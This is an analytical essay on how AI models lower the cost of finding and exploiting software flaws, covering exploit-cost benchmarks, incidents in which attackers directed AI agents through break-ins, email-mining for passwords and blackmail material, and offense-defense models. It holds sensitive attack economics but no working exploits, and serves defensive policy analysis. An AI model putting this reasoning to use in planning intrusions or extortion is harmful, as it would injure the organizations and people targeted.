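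All these prices appear to cover only the model. Anthropic also hired security professionals to check the most serious reports before sending them to developers. In 89 percent of 198 cases, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model did. An attacker can skip most of this checking, because an exploit that works proves the flaw is real.

### When more money doesn't buy an exploit

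*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a model received the patch that fixed it and had three attempts of up to 300 steps each. A program checked the results without human judgment.

Mythos Preview took control of V8 with 18 of the 41 flaws. Its 123 runs cost $204 each on average, or about $25,000 in total. That is about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, including the failed runs. The cost varied a lot between flaws. The model exploited one of them in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. Taking control of V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, so they would need further exploits to reach the rest of the computer.

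The other eight models were available to the public. They nearly always reached the flawed code, and most could often make it crash, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of V8. It did so with one flaw, when running in OpenAI's own coding tool. Those runs cost about $10 each, or about $1,200 for the single exploit, nearly the same as one of Mythos Preview's. Spending more on GPT-5.5 probably would not have produced the other 17 exploits, because the weaker models often got stuck long before they ran out of steps.

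The price therefore matters only once an attacker has a model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment, although the test version of the browser did not have all its defenses. If the two models made the same number of attempts at the same cost, the price of an exploit fell by a factor of 90. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview cost seven times as much per run as Opus 4.7. If it also cost seven times as much as Opus 4.6 in the Firefox experiment, the price still fell by a factor of 13.

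Carlini, Cheng and colleagues distinguish defenses that make an exploit impossible from those that only make it tedious to build. The second kind worked because skilled people's time was expensive, and they conclude that it may protect much less against a model that can repeat tedious steps cheaply.

### "Under $50" against "close to $100,000"

*AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026) reports a much larger saving. In a study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, AI agents spent under $50 to complete hacking challenges that would typically cost close to $100,000 if human researchers did them.

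Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes ten test websites, each with a flaw modeled on a real incident. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to break into each site and retrieve a hidden code. They succeeded on nine. Six of these cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10, so one success on each of the nine cost at most $36 in total.

Wiz did not measure what human work would have cost. An experienced tester solved all the challenges beforehand to make sure they were fair, but Wiz published no figure for the tester's time. The $100,000 probably comes from a list of bug bounties, rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws. Eight of the ten real flaws had a listed bounty, and these add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the challenge that the agents failed.

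A bounty mostly reflects how much damage a flaw could do, not how long it took to find. If the tester had spent four hours on each challenge at $100 an hour, the human cost would have been $4,000, and the agents would have been about 100 times cheaper instead of 2,000 times. That is still a very large saving, but the four-hour figure is invented.

The agents also had an easier task than a real attacker would. When Wiz gave them the whole domain instead of one website at a time, they solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In a real incident, an agent tried about 500 times in an hour to find out how an intruder had got in, and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and found the answer in about five minutes. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long tasks.

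The table compares what each price covers.

| Test | Price | Failed runs included? | Human work included? | What the agent was given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs | Yes | No | The program |
| Mythos Preview on Linux | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 per exploit | No | No | A known flaw |
| Mythos Preview in ExploitBench | About $1,400 per flaw exploited | Yes | None needed | A known flaw and its patch |
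| Wiz | Under $10 per success | Yes | No (building and directing the agent) | One website |

### Smart contracts, where the takings are visible

For most software, nobody knows how much an exploit would earn. Smart contracts are an exception. They are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency, so an exploit can take the money directly, and researchers can count it.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 12 smart contracts that thieves had exploited since the start of 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had eight attempts at attacking a simulated copy of each contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next best model. The amount Anthropic's best models took had been doubling about every three weeks.

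Cheng and colleagues did not publish what the attempts cost. Even if each of the 96 attempts had cost $2,000, as much as the more expensive Linux exploit, the total would have been $192,000, about half a percent of the takings.

However, the researchers chose contracts they knew were flawed, while a thief would also pay to search sound ones. At $2,000 per attempt and eight attempts per contract, searching a contract costs $16,000. The flawed contracts in this test held about $2.9 million on average, so searching would be profitable if more than about one contract in 180 were flawed. At $100 per attempt, the threshold would fall to about one in 3,600. Both figures assume that the thief reaches the money first and that other flawed contracts hold as much as these did. Thieves had already found these 12 worth robbing, so the average contract probably holds far less.

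### Software with few users

In a 2025 paper on monetizing exploits, Carlini and colleagues predicted that cheap AI would spread attacks to the many programs that had been safe mainly because they had few users.

To test this, the researchers randomly picked 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and reported flaws in 54 of them. They checked every report by hand and found that 19 of the flaws were real, three of them severe. Only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

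Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. That includes the extensions where the model found nothing, but not the checking. If each of the 54 checks took an hour at the average US wage of $34.55, the cost per severe flaw would be about $710. The three extensions had fewer than 3,000 users in total, so an attacker would have to earn an average of at least 9 cents per user to cover the cost of the model, or 71 cents to cover the checking as well. The model could not write working exploits. This attack was one of those the researchers considered too expensive until prices fell.

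The price seems to have fallen. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent on packages of reusable JavaScript code, looking for four common kinds of flaw. The agent cost about 9 cents per package, compared with $1.35 per browser extension in a test a year earlier, and this agent also wrote the exploits. Some packages yielded several valid exploits, so each one cost about 5 cents. The two tests covered different software and flaws, so only part of the difference comes from better and cheaper models.

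The 2025 prediction was based partly on the assumption that models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, they could do little against popular, well-tested software and would be most useful to criminals on programs that no expert had examined. Mythos Preview has disproved that assumption by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one ExploitBench task, it carried out a plan that Lee, an expert in such exploits, had discussed with another specialist and dismissed as too complex.

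Attackers with such a model would probably expand to little-used software while still attacking popular programs. Suppose an exploit for a popular program costs $20,000 and reaches a million people worth $1 each to the attacker, while one for a small program costs $100 and reaches 5,000 people worth the same amount. Both are profitable, and an attacker who can run many agents at once can develop both.

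Access to the model still matters, but in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. Defenders can run the same searches, and many small developers could afford them at these prices.

### What a patch gives away

A patch makes the flaw it fixes easier to find, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, and the lines that changed usually show where the flaw was. For open-source software, the change itself is public, often with a description of the problem. Attackers can therefore often skip the search for the flaw and target people who haven't installed the patch.

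In ExploitBench, where every model received the patch, even weak models nearly always reached the flawed code. Mythos Preview wrote its Linux exploits from little more than a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the patch. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that this step used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, report that a single operator attacked the print servers with a few hundred agents and a cheap open-weight model. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in under four hours. By the end, they had compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools.

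Organizations usually take much longer than four days to install patches. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use. An organization that installs a patch 87 days after a flaw becomes public is exposed for a week if the exploit appears on day 80, but for 83 days if it appears on day four.

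Attackers as a whole are getting faster, but by less than the print-server case suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. The median could also fall because attackers started exploiting fewer old flaws, even if none of them worked faster.

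Other figures suggest little change. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as before, although more flaws were published. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. But these figures stop in June, before the attack on the print servers. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

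VulnCheck also counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. These figures are weak evidence of how much criminals use AI, because a criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to publish it.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google had identified the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's developer. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but mistakes in their code probably hindered them.

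*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued after the announcement of Mythos Preview that a wide gap remained between what models could do in a laboratory and what criminals did with them. It argued that AI mainly made existing methods faster and cheaper. The print-server attack narrows that gap, but it also fits the argument, since the agents used flaws that were already public.

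CSIS also points out that many intruders log in with stolen or leaked passwords. Weaknesses in how organizations manage accounts and logins played a material part in almost 90 percent of the cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. A cheaper exploit may not save attackers any money on getting in if they already have a working password.

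## Who gets attacked when each break-in is cheap?

Until recently, a software company with 50 employees had little to fear from expert hackers, even if its security was poor. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by Irregular, one of the two security companies behind the Wiz hacking study, attributes this to attacker scarcity. Few people can carry out a sophisticated break-in, and they spend their time on richer targets.

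A shortage of skilled attackers can protect a company even when robbing it would be profitable. Suppose the richest victim within a gang's reach would pay $10 million, the second richest half as much, the third a third as much, and so on down to the 200th, which would pay $50,000. If each break-in takes $50,000 worth of skilled work, the first 199 are all profitable. But if the gang has enough skilled members for only 20 break-ins a year, it attacks the 20 richest and ignores the 21st, which would have paid about $476,000.

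Now suppose agents cut the cost of a break-in to $5,000 and the gang can run as many as it likes. The gang continues down the list to the 2,000th victim, whose $5,000 payment just covers the cost of the break-in.

| | Skilled people only | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per year | 20 | 2,000 |
| Payment from the median victim | About $950,000 | About $10,000 |
| Total payments | $36 million | $82 million |
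| Total cost | $1 million | $10 million |

The gang attacks 100 times as many organizations but takes little more than twice as much money. Most of the new victims are small, and each loses an amount that would not have interested the gang before.

The example assumes only one gang. Ten gangs of the same size could already reach the 200th victim, so scarcity protects small organizations only while there are few capable gangs. The example also assumes that agents do all the work, including negotiating and collecting the money. If a person still had to spend a day on each payment, 2,000 payments would take one person about eight years.

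### Companies that relied on being ignored

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year.

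Murphy and Stone suggest that many of these companies spend little on security because they don't expect an attack, and that until recently most of them were right. Much of the harm from stolen customer data also falls on the customers rather than the company. Companies typically increase their security budgets only after a successful attack.

AI weakens this protection, according to Murphy and Stone. An agent can run an attack without constant supervision, and people with little training can attempt attacks that used to require an expert. Investigators also lose clues such as reused code and the hours an attacker works, so more people may be willing to risk arrest. Threat analysts told Johnson (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026) that hackers increasingly build new software for each victim, which makes it harder to recognize a group by its tools.

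Attacks also come sooner after a flaw becomes public. The operator who attacked the print servers in September 2026 used flaws that had been public for four days. A company that took the full two weeks that a good UK policy allows for patching would have been exposed for another ten days.

Large organizations can fall behind on security too. The US credit agency Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. One audit found eight weaknesses in how it installed patches, but the company did not fix them in time. In March 2017 it patched most of its systems within days of learning about a serious flaw, but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through that application in May and stayed until the end of July, taking records on about 148 million Americans.

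The survey figures show how many businesses were easy to attack, but not how many were worth attacking. Murphy and Stone infer that a shortage of skilled attackers kept most of them safe. Small companies may instead have had too little money or data to justify the work of collecting a ransom, in which case cheaper break-ins would make less difference. In an extreme case, the 2017 WannaCry attack spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

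### Finding something the victim will pay for

A criminal who breaks into a small company or a home computer may find nothing worth selling. Ransomware works poorly against people with backups. Carlini and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that models could search each victim's files for whatever that victim would pay to protect.

They tested this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool for finding sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95 percent correct.

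The conventional tool cost about $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model justified the extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the attacker. SecurityWeek reported an 80 percent annual fall in model prices. At that rate, the same search would have cost $12 to $20 by early 2026, and the break-even value of a password would have been about 8 cents. If prices kept falling this fast, the search would cost about $3 to $6 by the end of 2026, two to four times as much as the conventional tool.

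The second test was closer to blackmail. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the person wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a coworker, which required combining information from more than one email to work out which of two women was his wife.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this reliably, and running it on everyone's emails would have cost several thousand dollars. If the cost was $3,000, or $20 per employee, an attacker who found one affair would have needed at least $3,000 from that victim to break even. After an 80 percent fall in price, $600 would be enough.

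These tests show that a model can raise how much an attacker earns from each victim, so more victims become worth attacking even if the cost of breaking in stays the same. But people no longer email passwords as freely as they did at Enron, and a company that discovers a theft can change its passwords. The Enron emails are also public and well known, so the models may have seen them in training. No one tested whether the man would have paid.

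### Break-ins that agents carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude in an espionage campaign. People chose about 30 targets and built software that let Claude agents attack them. The agents scanned networks, exploited a flaw, collected passwords and keys, and moved on to other computers. They did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but a person directed the final download of the stolen data. The campaign succeeded against only a few targets.

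Most criminals were not using AI this way at the time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine percent had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium or high risk rose over the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their analysis covers only Claude users, and only accounts about which Anthropic had enough detail.

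By autumn, ready-made tools were doing more of this work. Artex, a free program built for security testing, uses a language model to carry out break-ins. In a November alert reprinted as JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to attack several organizations at once. Some attacks took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. The original developer removed the code in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

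Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, as told by an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how to search or what to look for. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled its database. Agents can fail often, and this is a single success that CrowdStrike chose to describe. But an organization like this could expect few such attacks when each one took a specialist's time.

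### What rose in autumn 2026

In November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They described attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The officials said the tools were fast, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale but exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard security measures would have stopped nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

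Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a number for this rise. Earlier in the autumn, on September 22, Martin had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not observed one.

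One explanation is that attackers used AI tools for attacks they would have made anyway, so AI-assisted attacks rose while the total stayed roughly the same. Victims may also have reported attacks weeks after they happened. The tools also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, so defenders may notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones.

Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, describes a Reuters survey in which 16 security companies reported that break-ins overall had increased by 30 to 100 percent. Some were so busy that they turned victims away, though some disagreed that AI was overwhelming them. These companies sell help with break-ins, so they have an interest in reporting a surge. But the figures could also be too low, because companies may not count the victims they turn away.

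The largest recorded jump was in Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports fewer than 200 cases of unauthorized access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 for all of September. The daily rate therefore rose from fewer than seven in spring to about ten in September and 52 in October.

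The number of attacks probably rose by less than that. Many companies store data with the same cloud providers, so one break-in can lead to many reports. In November, attackers broke into the Japanese firm Plaid, which runs a service called KARTE, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies. If each of them had filed a report, this one attack would have produced more reports than Japan's regulator received from all companies between April and mid-October.

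Attacks on such providers did increase, according to a private research firm's survey described in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Breaches at providers stayed below ten a month until summer but rose to 52 in November, about a fifth of the 237 breaches the firm counted.

Japan may also have been unusually exposed to AI-enabled attacks. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that foreign hackers used to avoid Japanese companies because they couldn't read the language. Conventional software can have a similar problem. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the Enron emails into Japanese, a conventional tool found 233 passwords, about 100 fewer than in English, while a language model's results varied by no more than 6 percent across ten languages. If language was the main obstacle, other countries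 should not expect a jump as large as Japan's.

Some of the October reports may concern older break-ins. The law requires companies to report a leak when they discover it, and a wave of alarming news gives them a reason to look.

On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the bureau did not name the agencies attacked or announce any arrests. The warning followed widespread computer outages in the United States, most of which officials blamed on technical faults. The warning is good evidence that such campaigns exist, but it gives no count to compare with earlier years.

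### Have the victims become smaller?

An increase in attacks would not show that attackers had moved to smaller targets. In the invented example, the number of victims rose a hundredfold and the median payment fell by about 99 percent. Ransomware payments sorted by victim size would show such a shift, but this autumn's warnings mostly describe attackers' methods and list affected industries.

Japan's regulator released preliminary statistics of this kind for the first time this year, so there is no earlier breakdown to compare them with. Of the 830 cases in October, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each. That threshold is too high for picking out small companies, since a chain of shops could have 90,000 customers on file.

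The victims in the news are mostly large, but journalists are more likely to report a break-in at an airline than one at a dental practice. Xinhua lists Sony Life Insurance, the video game publisher Bandai Namco and All Nippon Airways, among others, and Martin mentions an attack on the European Commission that reportedly involved Artex.

The attack on the print servers fits the prediction better, because half of the 395 organizations it compromised were schools. But the attacker targeted everyone who ran the flawed program, so the high share of schools may only reflect who uses that program and who is slow to update it. Mass attacks with ready-made exploits hit small organizations long before AI. In this case, AI reduced the time and skill needed to write the exploits.

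Small organizations can also lose data when attackers break into one of their providers. If breaking into a provider with 2,200 business customers costs $20,000, the attacker pays about $9 per customer. Attacking each customer separately at $500 would cost $1.1 million. The private survey found that attackers specifically target such providers, which suggests that criminals have noticed this difference. The FBI describes a similar case in which attackers compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers.

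A small company that uses such a provider may therefore be at greater risk even if its own security improves. Murphy and Stone predicted that attackers would find it worthwhile to break into small organizations one at a time. A rise in the number of small victims would not prove them right, because it could come from attacks on shared providers.

### Faster attacks and better attacks

Some researchers think AI has made attackers more productive without making them much more dangerous. CSIS cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by AI-enabled groups rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, but adds that most of these attacks used existing methods. It expects mid-level groups to gain the most, since they know enough to correct a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff for large operations. Beginners often couldn't tell when the code a model gave them was wrong.

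CSIS published this in spring 2026, and the FBI's later description of Artex suggests that beginners now need less knowledge. The NCSC agrees with CSIS that the methods are old, but many small organizations have not defended themselves against them.

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, the political scientist Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI improves attackers' efficiency much more than their effectiveness. Efficiency is how much an attacker gets done with a given effort, and effectiveness is how reliably the attacker gets into a system and achieves a goal there. Attackers have to deceive defenders and stay hidden, and models are worse at deception than at detection. The Chinese campaign failed against most of its targets and relied almost entirely on well-known tools, which a well-equipped defender can recognize.

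Maschmeyer also compares two break-ins at the Mexican government. Hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT stole 150 gigabytes of data and needed more than 1,000 prompts to guide the models. A month earlier, a group using conventional methods had stolen more than 15 times as much. The amount of data stolen is a poor measure of damage, and the conventional group may have had more people. According to CSIS, a single person directed the AI-assisted break-in, which reached nine government agencies.

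Part of this argument is already out of date. Maschmeyer wrote that models struggle to produce original exploits, but Mythos Preview has exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The point about staying hidden has held up better so far. The NCSC still describes the automated attacks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later tools may be quieter.

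How much effectiveness matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten. A spy who uses it to get into one particular ministry will probably fail. For a criminal who will take any victim, each success costs $1,000 on average, and the failures matter only if they lead to arrest. Maschmeyer therefore agrees with Murphy and Stone about small organizations, and expects those that can't afford good defenses to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

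Cheaper labor changes little for the richest targets, because they were already worth attacking when people had to be paid to do all the work. Suppose 50 people, each paid $100,000, spend a year preparing to steal $1 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Their pay totals $5 million, or half a percent of the takings. Even if only one such attempt in ten succeeded, labor would cost 5 percent of the takings.

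## In theory, does AI cut defenders' costs as much as attackers'?

Defenders also pay some costs once and others for every target. Someone has to create a defense, such as a patch or a spam filter, and then each organization that wants the protection may have to install it. AI could cut both creation and installation costs, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### Writing a patch and installing it

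Suppose a patch costs $10,000 to write and 20,000 organizations each spend $500 installing it, for a total of $10.01 million. If AI wrote the patch for free, the total would fall by 0.1 percent. If AI instead cut the cost of each installation to $50, the total would fall by about 90 percent.

Installation is expensive because an organization has to find the computers that need the patch, check that it doesn't disrupt other programs, and restart systems that people are using. Skipping the check could cost more than it saves. If the patch broke something at 1 percent of the organizations and each failure cost $50,000, the 200 failures would cost $10 million, as much as installing the patch everywhere.

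An attacker who spends $2,000 on an exploit and $1 on each organization can try all 20,000 for $22,000.

Each organization also decides for itself whether to install the patch. One with a 1 percent chance of losing $40,000 expects to lose $400, so it won't pay $500 to install the patch, but it would pay $50. Making the patch free to write doesn't change that decision. Free patch-writing makes a bigger difference for software with few users. If only ten organizations use a program, it cuts the total cost of writing and installing the patch from $15,000 to $5,000.

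A mail filter costs much less to install. If an email provider spends $5 million developing one and switches it on for 100 million users, it spends 5 cents per user, and the users don't have to do anything. Healey (2021) argues in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that defenders need innovations like this, whose effects multiply across the whole internet. Self-updating browsers come close, because the developer installs the patch for everyone.

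The filter still has a marginal cost for every message it checks. If each user receives 20 messages a day and a language model reads them all, the provider pays $6 million a day. This assumes a price of $3 per 1,000 messages, the low end of the estimate by Heiding and colleagues. The provider would probably use a cheaper filter first and send only doubtful messages to the model. If that were one message in 100, the model would cost $60,000 a day.

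### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

How much AI helps defenders also depends on how their individual efforts combine. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses three cases that Jack Hirshleifer had analyzed in 1983, and illustrates them with the walls of a city:

- In the total effort case, also called sum of efforts, protection depends on everybody's work added together, as when many builders strengthen one wall.
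- In the weakest link case, it depends on whoever does least, as when an enemy can climb the wall at its lowest point.
- In the best shot case, it depends on whoever does most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Writing a patch is a best-shot problem. Once one programmer has written a good patch, other people's attempts add nothing, so it is enough for AI to help one capable team. Installing the patch can be a weakest-link problem. If 100 companies have access to the same system and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving a gap, the chance of at least one gap is 63 percent. If only 99 of them use AI tools, the hundredth can still leave a gap that exposes the system.

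Varian shows that when defenders' costs differ, a larger group tends to be more secure in the total effort case but less secure in the weakest link case. With total effort, the defender with the lowest costs determines how much protection there is, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody with very low costs. The defender with the highest costs determines it when security depends on the weakest link. In the total effort case, however, the others leave all the work to the defender who gains most from it relative to the cost, who does less than would be best for the group.

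Varian then adds an attacker and lets the chance of a break-in depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Let c be the defender's cost per unit of effort and v the defender's loss from a break-in. Let d be the attacker's cost per unit of effort and w the attacker's gain from a break-in. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up. If it is larger, the attacker keeps going and the defender has to make the greatest effort possible.

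Suppose a unit of effort costs either side $10, and the defender would lose $1,000 and the attacker would gain $200 from a successful attack. A unit of effort then costs the defender 1 percent of its stake and the attacker 5 percent, so the attacker gives up. If AI cuts both costs to $1, both shares fall to a tenth and the attacker still gives up. But if only the attacker's cost falls to $1, its share drops to 0.5 percent, below the defender's 1 percent, and the attack is worth making. Because the defender has five times as much at stake, AI can cut the attacker's cost by up to five times as large a factor as the defender's before the outcome changes.

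Victims often lose more than criminals gain. WannaCry's creators, for example, earned a tiny fraction of what their victims lost. But a company considers only its own losses, so it may act as if v were small when most of the harm falls on its customers.

### What remains of safety in numbers

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that most people are not victims of online attacks, even though nearly everybody has some security weakness, because a mass attacker faces the sum of everyone's efforts rather than each user's weakest link. An attack on a million people has to be profitable on average, so the people who take precautions also protect those who don't.

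Their example is a bank password based on the name of the user's dog. An attacker who learns the name might get into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Suppose the trick opens one account in 10,000 and each yields $1,000, so a million users bring in $100,000. If someone paid the average US wage takes five minutes to find each dog's name, a million names cost about $2.9 million. At the four cents Heiding and colleagues paid per AI-researched email, the names cost $40,000, and the attacker makes $60,000.

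The argument still holds at the lower price, but users collectively have to do more to stay safe. At the US wage, the attack had to work on about one account in 350 to break even. At four cents, it has to work on only one in 25,000. If enough people chose better passwords to bring the rate down to one in 30,000, the attack would lose money, even though 33 of the million accounts would still be vulnerable. The example ignores the cost of getting the money out, which also protects careless users.

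### Many different attempts on one target

When attempts are cheap, an attacker can also try many ways into the same organization. Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one method, so a defense that stops one attempt stops them all. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what happens if AI agents come up with a different attack each time. If an organization has n defenses, each of which fails with probability p, and attackers make k independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through everything is

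L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^k

With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have a 0.1 percent chance of success. Five million attempts would almost certainly succeed. But adding 17 defenses of the same quality would bring the chance back below 0.1 percent, and so would cutting the failure rate of the original ten to 10 percent each. Attackers have to increase their attempts exponentially to keep up with a steady increase in the number of defenses.

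This helps defenders only if the defenses are independent. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a way around all of them, such as an administrator's password, then 5,000 attempts have a 99 percent chance of at least one success, no matter how many defenses there are. Lohn also notes that an organization may find it hard to add many defenses without slowing its own work.

Attackers are more dangerous if they learn from earlier attempts. Lohn supposes that an attacker who has beaten one defense can get past it every time afterwards. If there are n defenses and each fails with probability p, the attacker then needs n(1 − p)/p attempts on average. With 15 defenses that each fail 5 percent of the time, that is 285 attempts, compared with roughly 33 quintillion if the attacker had to beat all 15 in a single attempt.

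The defender then has to detect the attacker before the last defense breaks. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance of making 285 attempts unnoticed is about one in two million. With 100,000 such attackers, the chance that at least one breaks in is a little under 5 percent. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to about 9 percent. If the defender instead doubles the number of defenses, the average number of attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate, the chance falls to one or two in 100 million.

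These figures assume that the defender repairs everything after each detection and that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned. Lohn thinks attackers would be reluctant to share widely, because defenders might be listening.

The relative speed of attacker and defender also matters a great deal. Suppose an intruder must get through ten defenses in sequence, and the defender takes as long, on average, to spot the intruder as the intruder takes to beat one defense. The intruder's chance of getting through unnoticed is e^−10, or about one in 22,000. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender doesn't, the chance rises to e^−5, or about one in 150. Lohn says it is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Software already does many steps on both sides, and defenders can slow some steps down, for example by requiring a person to approve large data transfers.

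### When both sides search for flaws

AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws in the same software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked which side benefits if both search harder. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same number at random. If each finds ten, the attacker has, on average, nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

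In the formula, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, which is true only if everyone installs the patch. The table extends the example to organizations that install only some of the patches, and shows the average number of flaws the attacker can use against one organization.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | All patches installed | 80% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
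| 10 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

If organizations install 80 percent of patches, more searching on both sides still eventually helps defenders, but the attacker always has a vulnerability to exploit. If they install half or fewer, there is no turning point, and more searching on both sides always helps the attacker. Murphy and Stone, drawing on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, discuss organizations that update late. For some of these, the last column may be more realistic.

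An attacker often needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, the attacker has to find two, on average, to get one that the defender missed. That number rises to ten if the defender has found 90 and to 100 if the defender has found 99. If finding a flaw costs both sides the same, the defender has spent 25 times as much as the attacker in the first case, nine times as much in the second and about the same in the third. This ratio is one way to measure the offense-defense balance, and it improves for the defender only late in the search.

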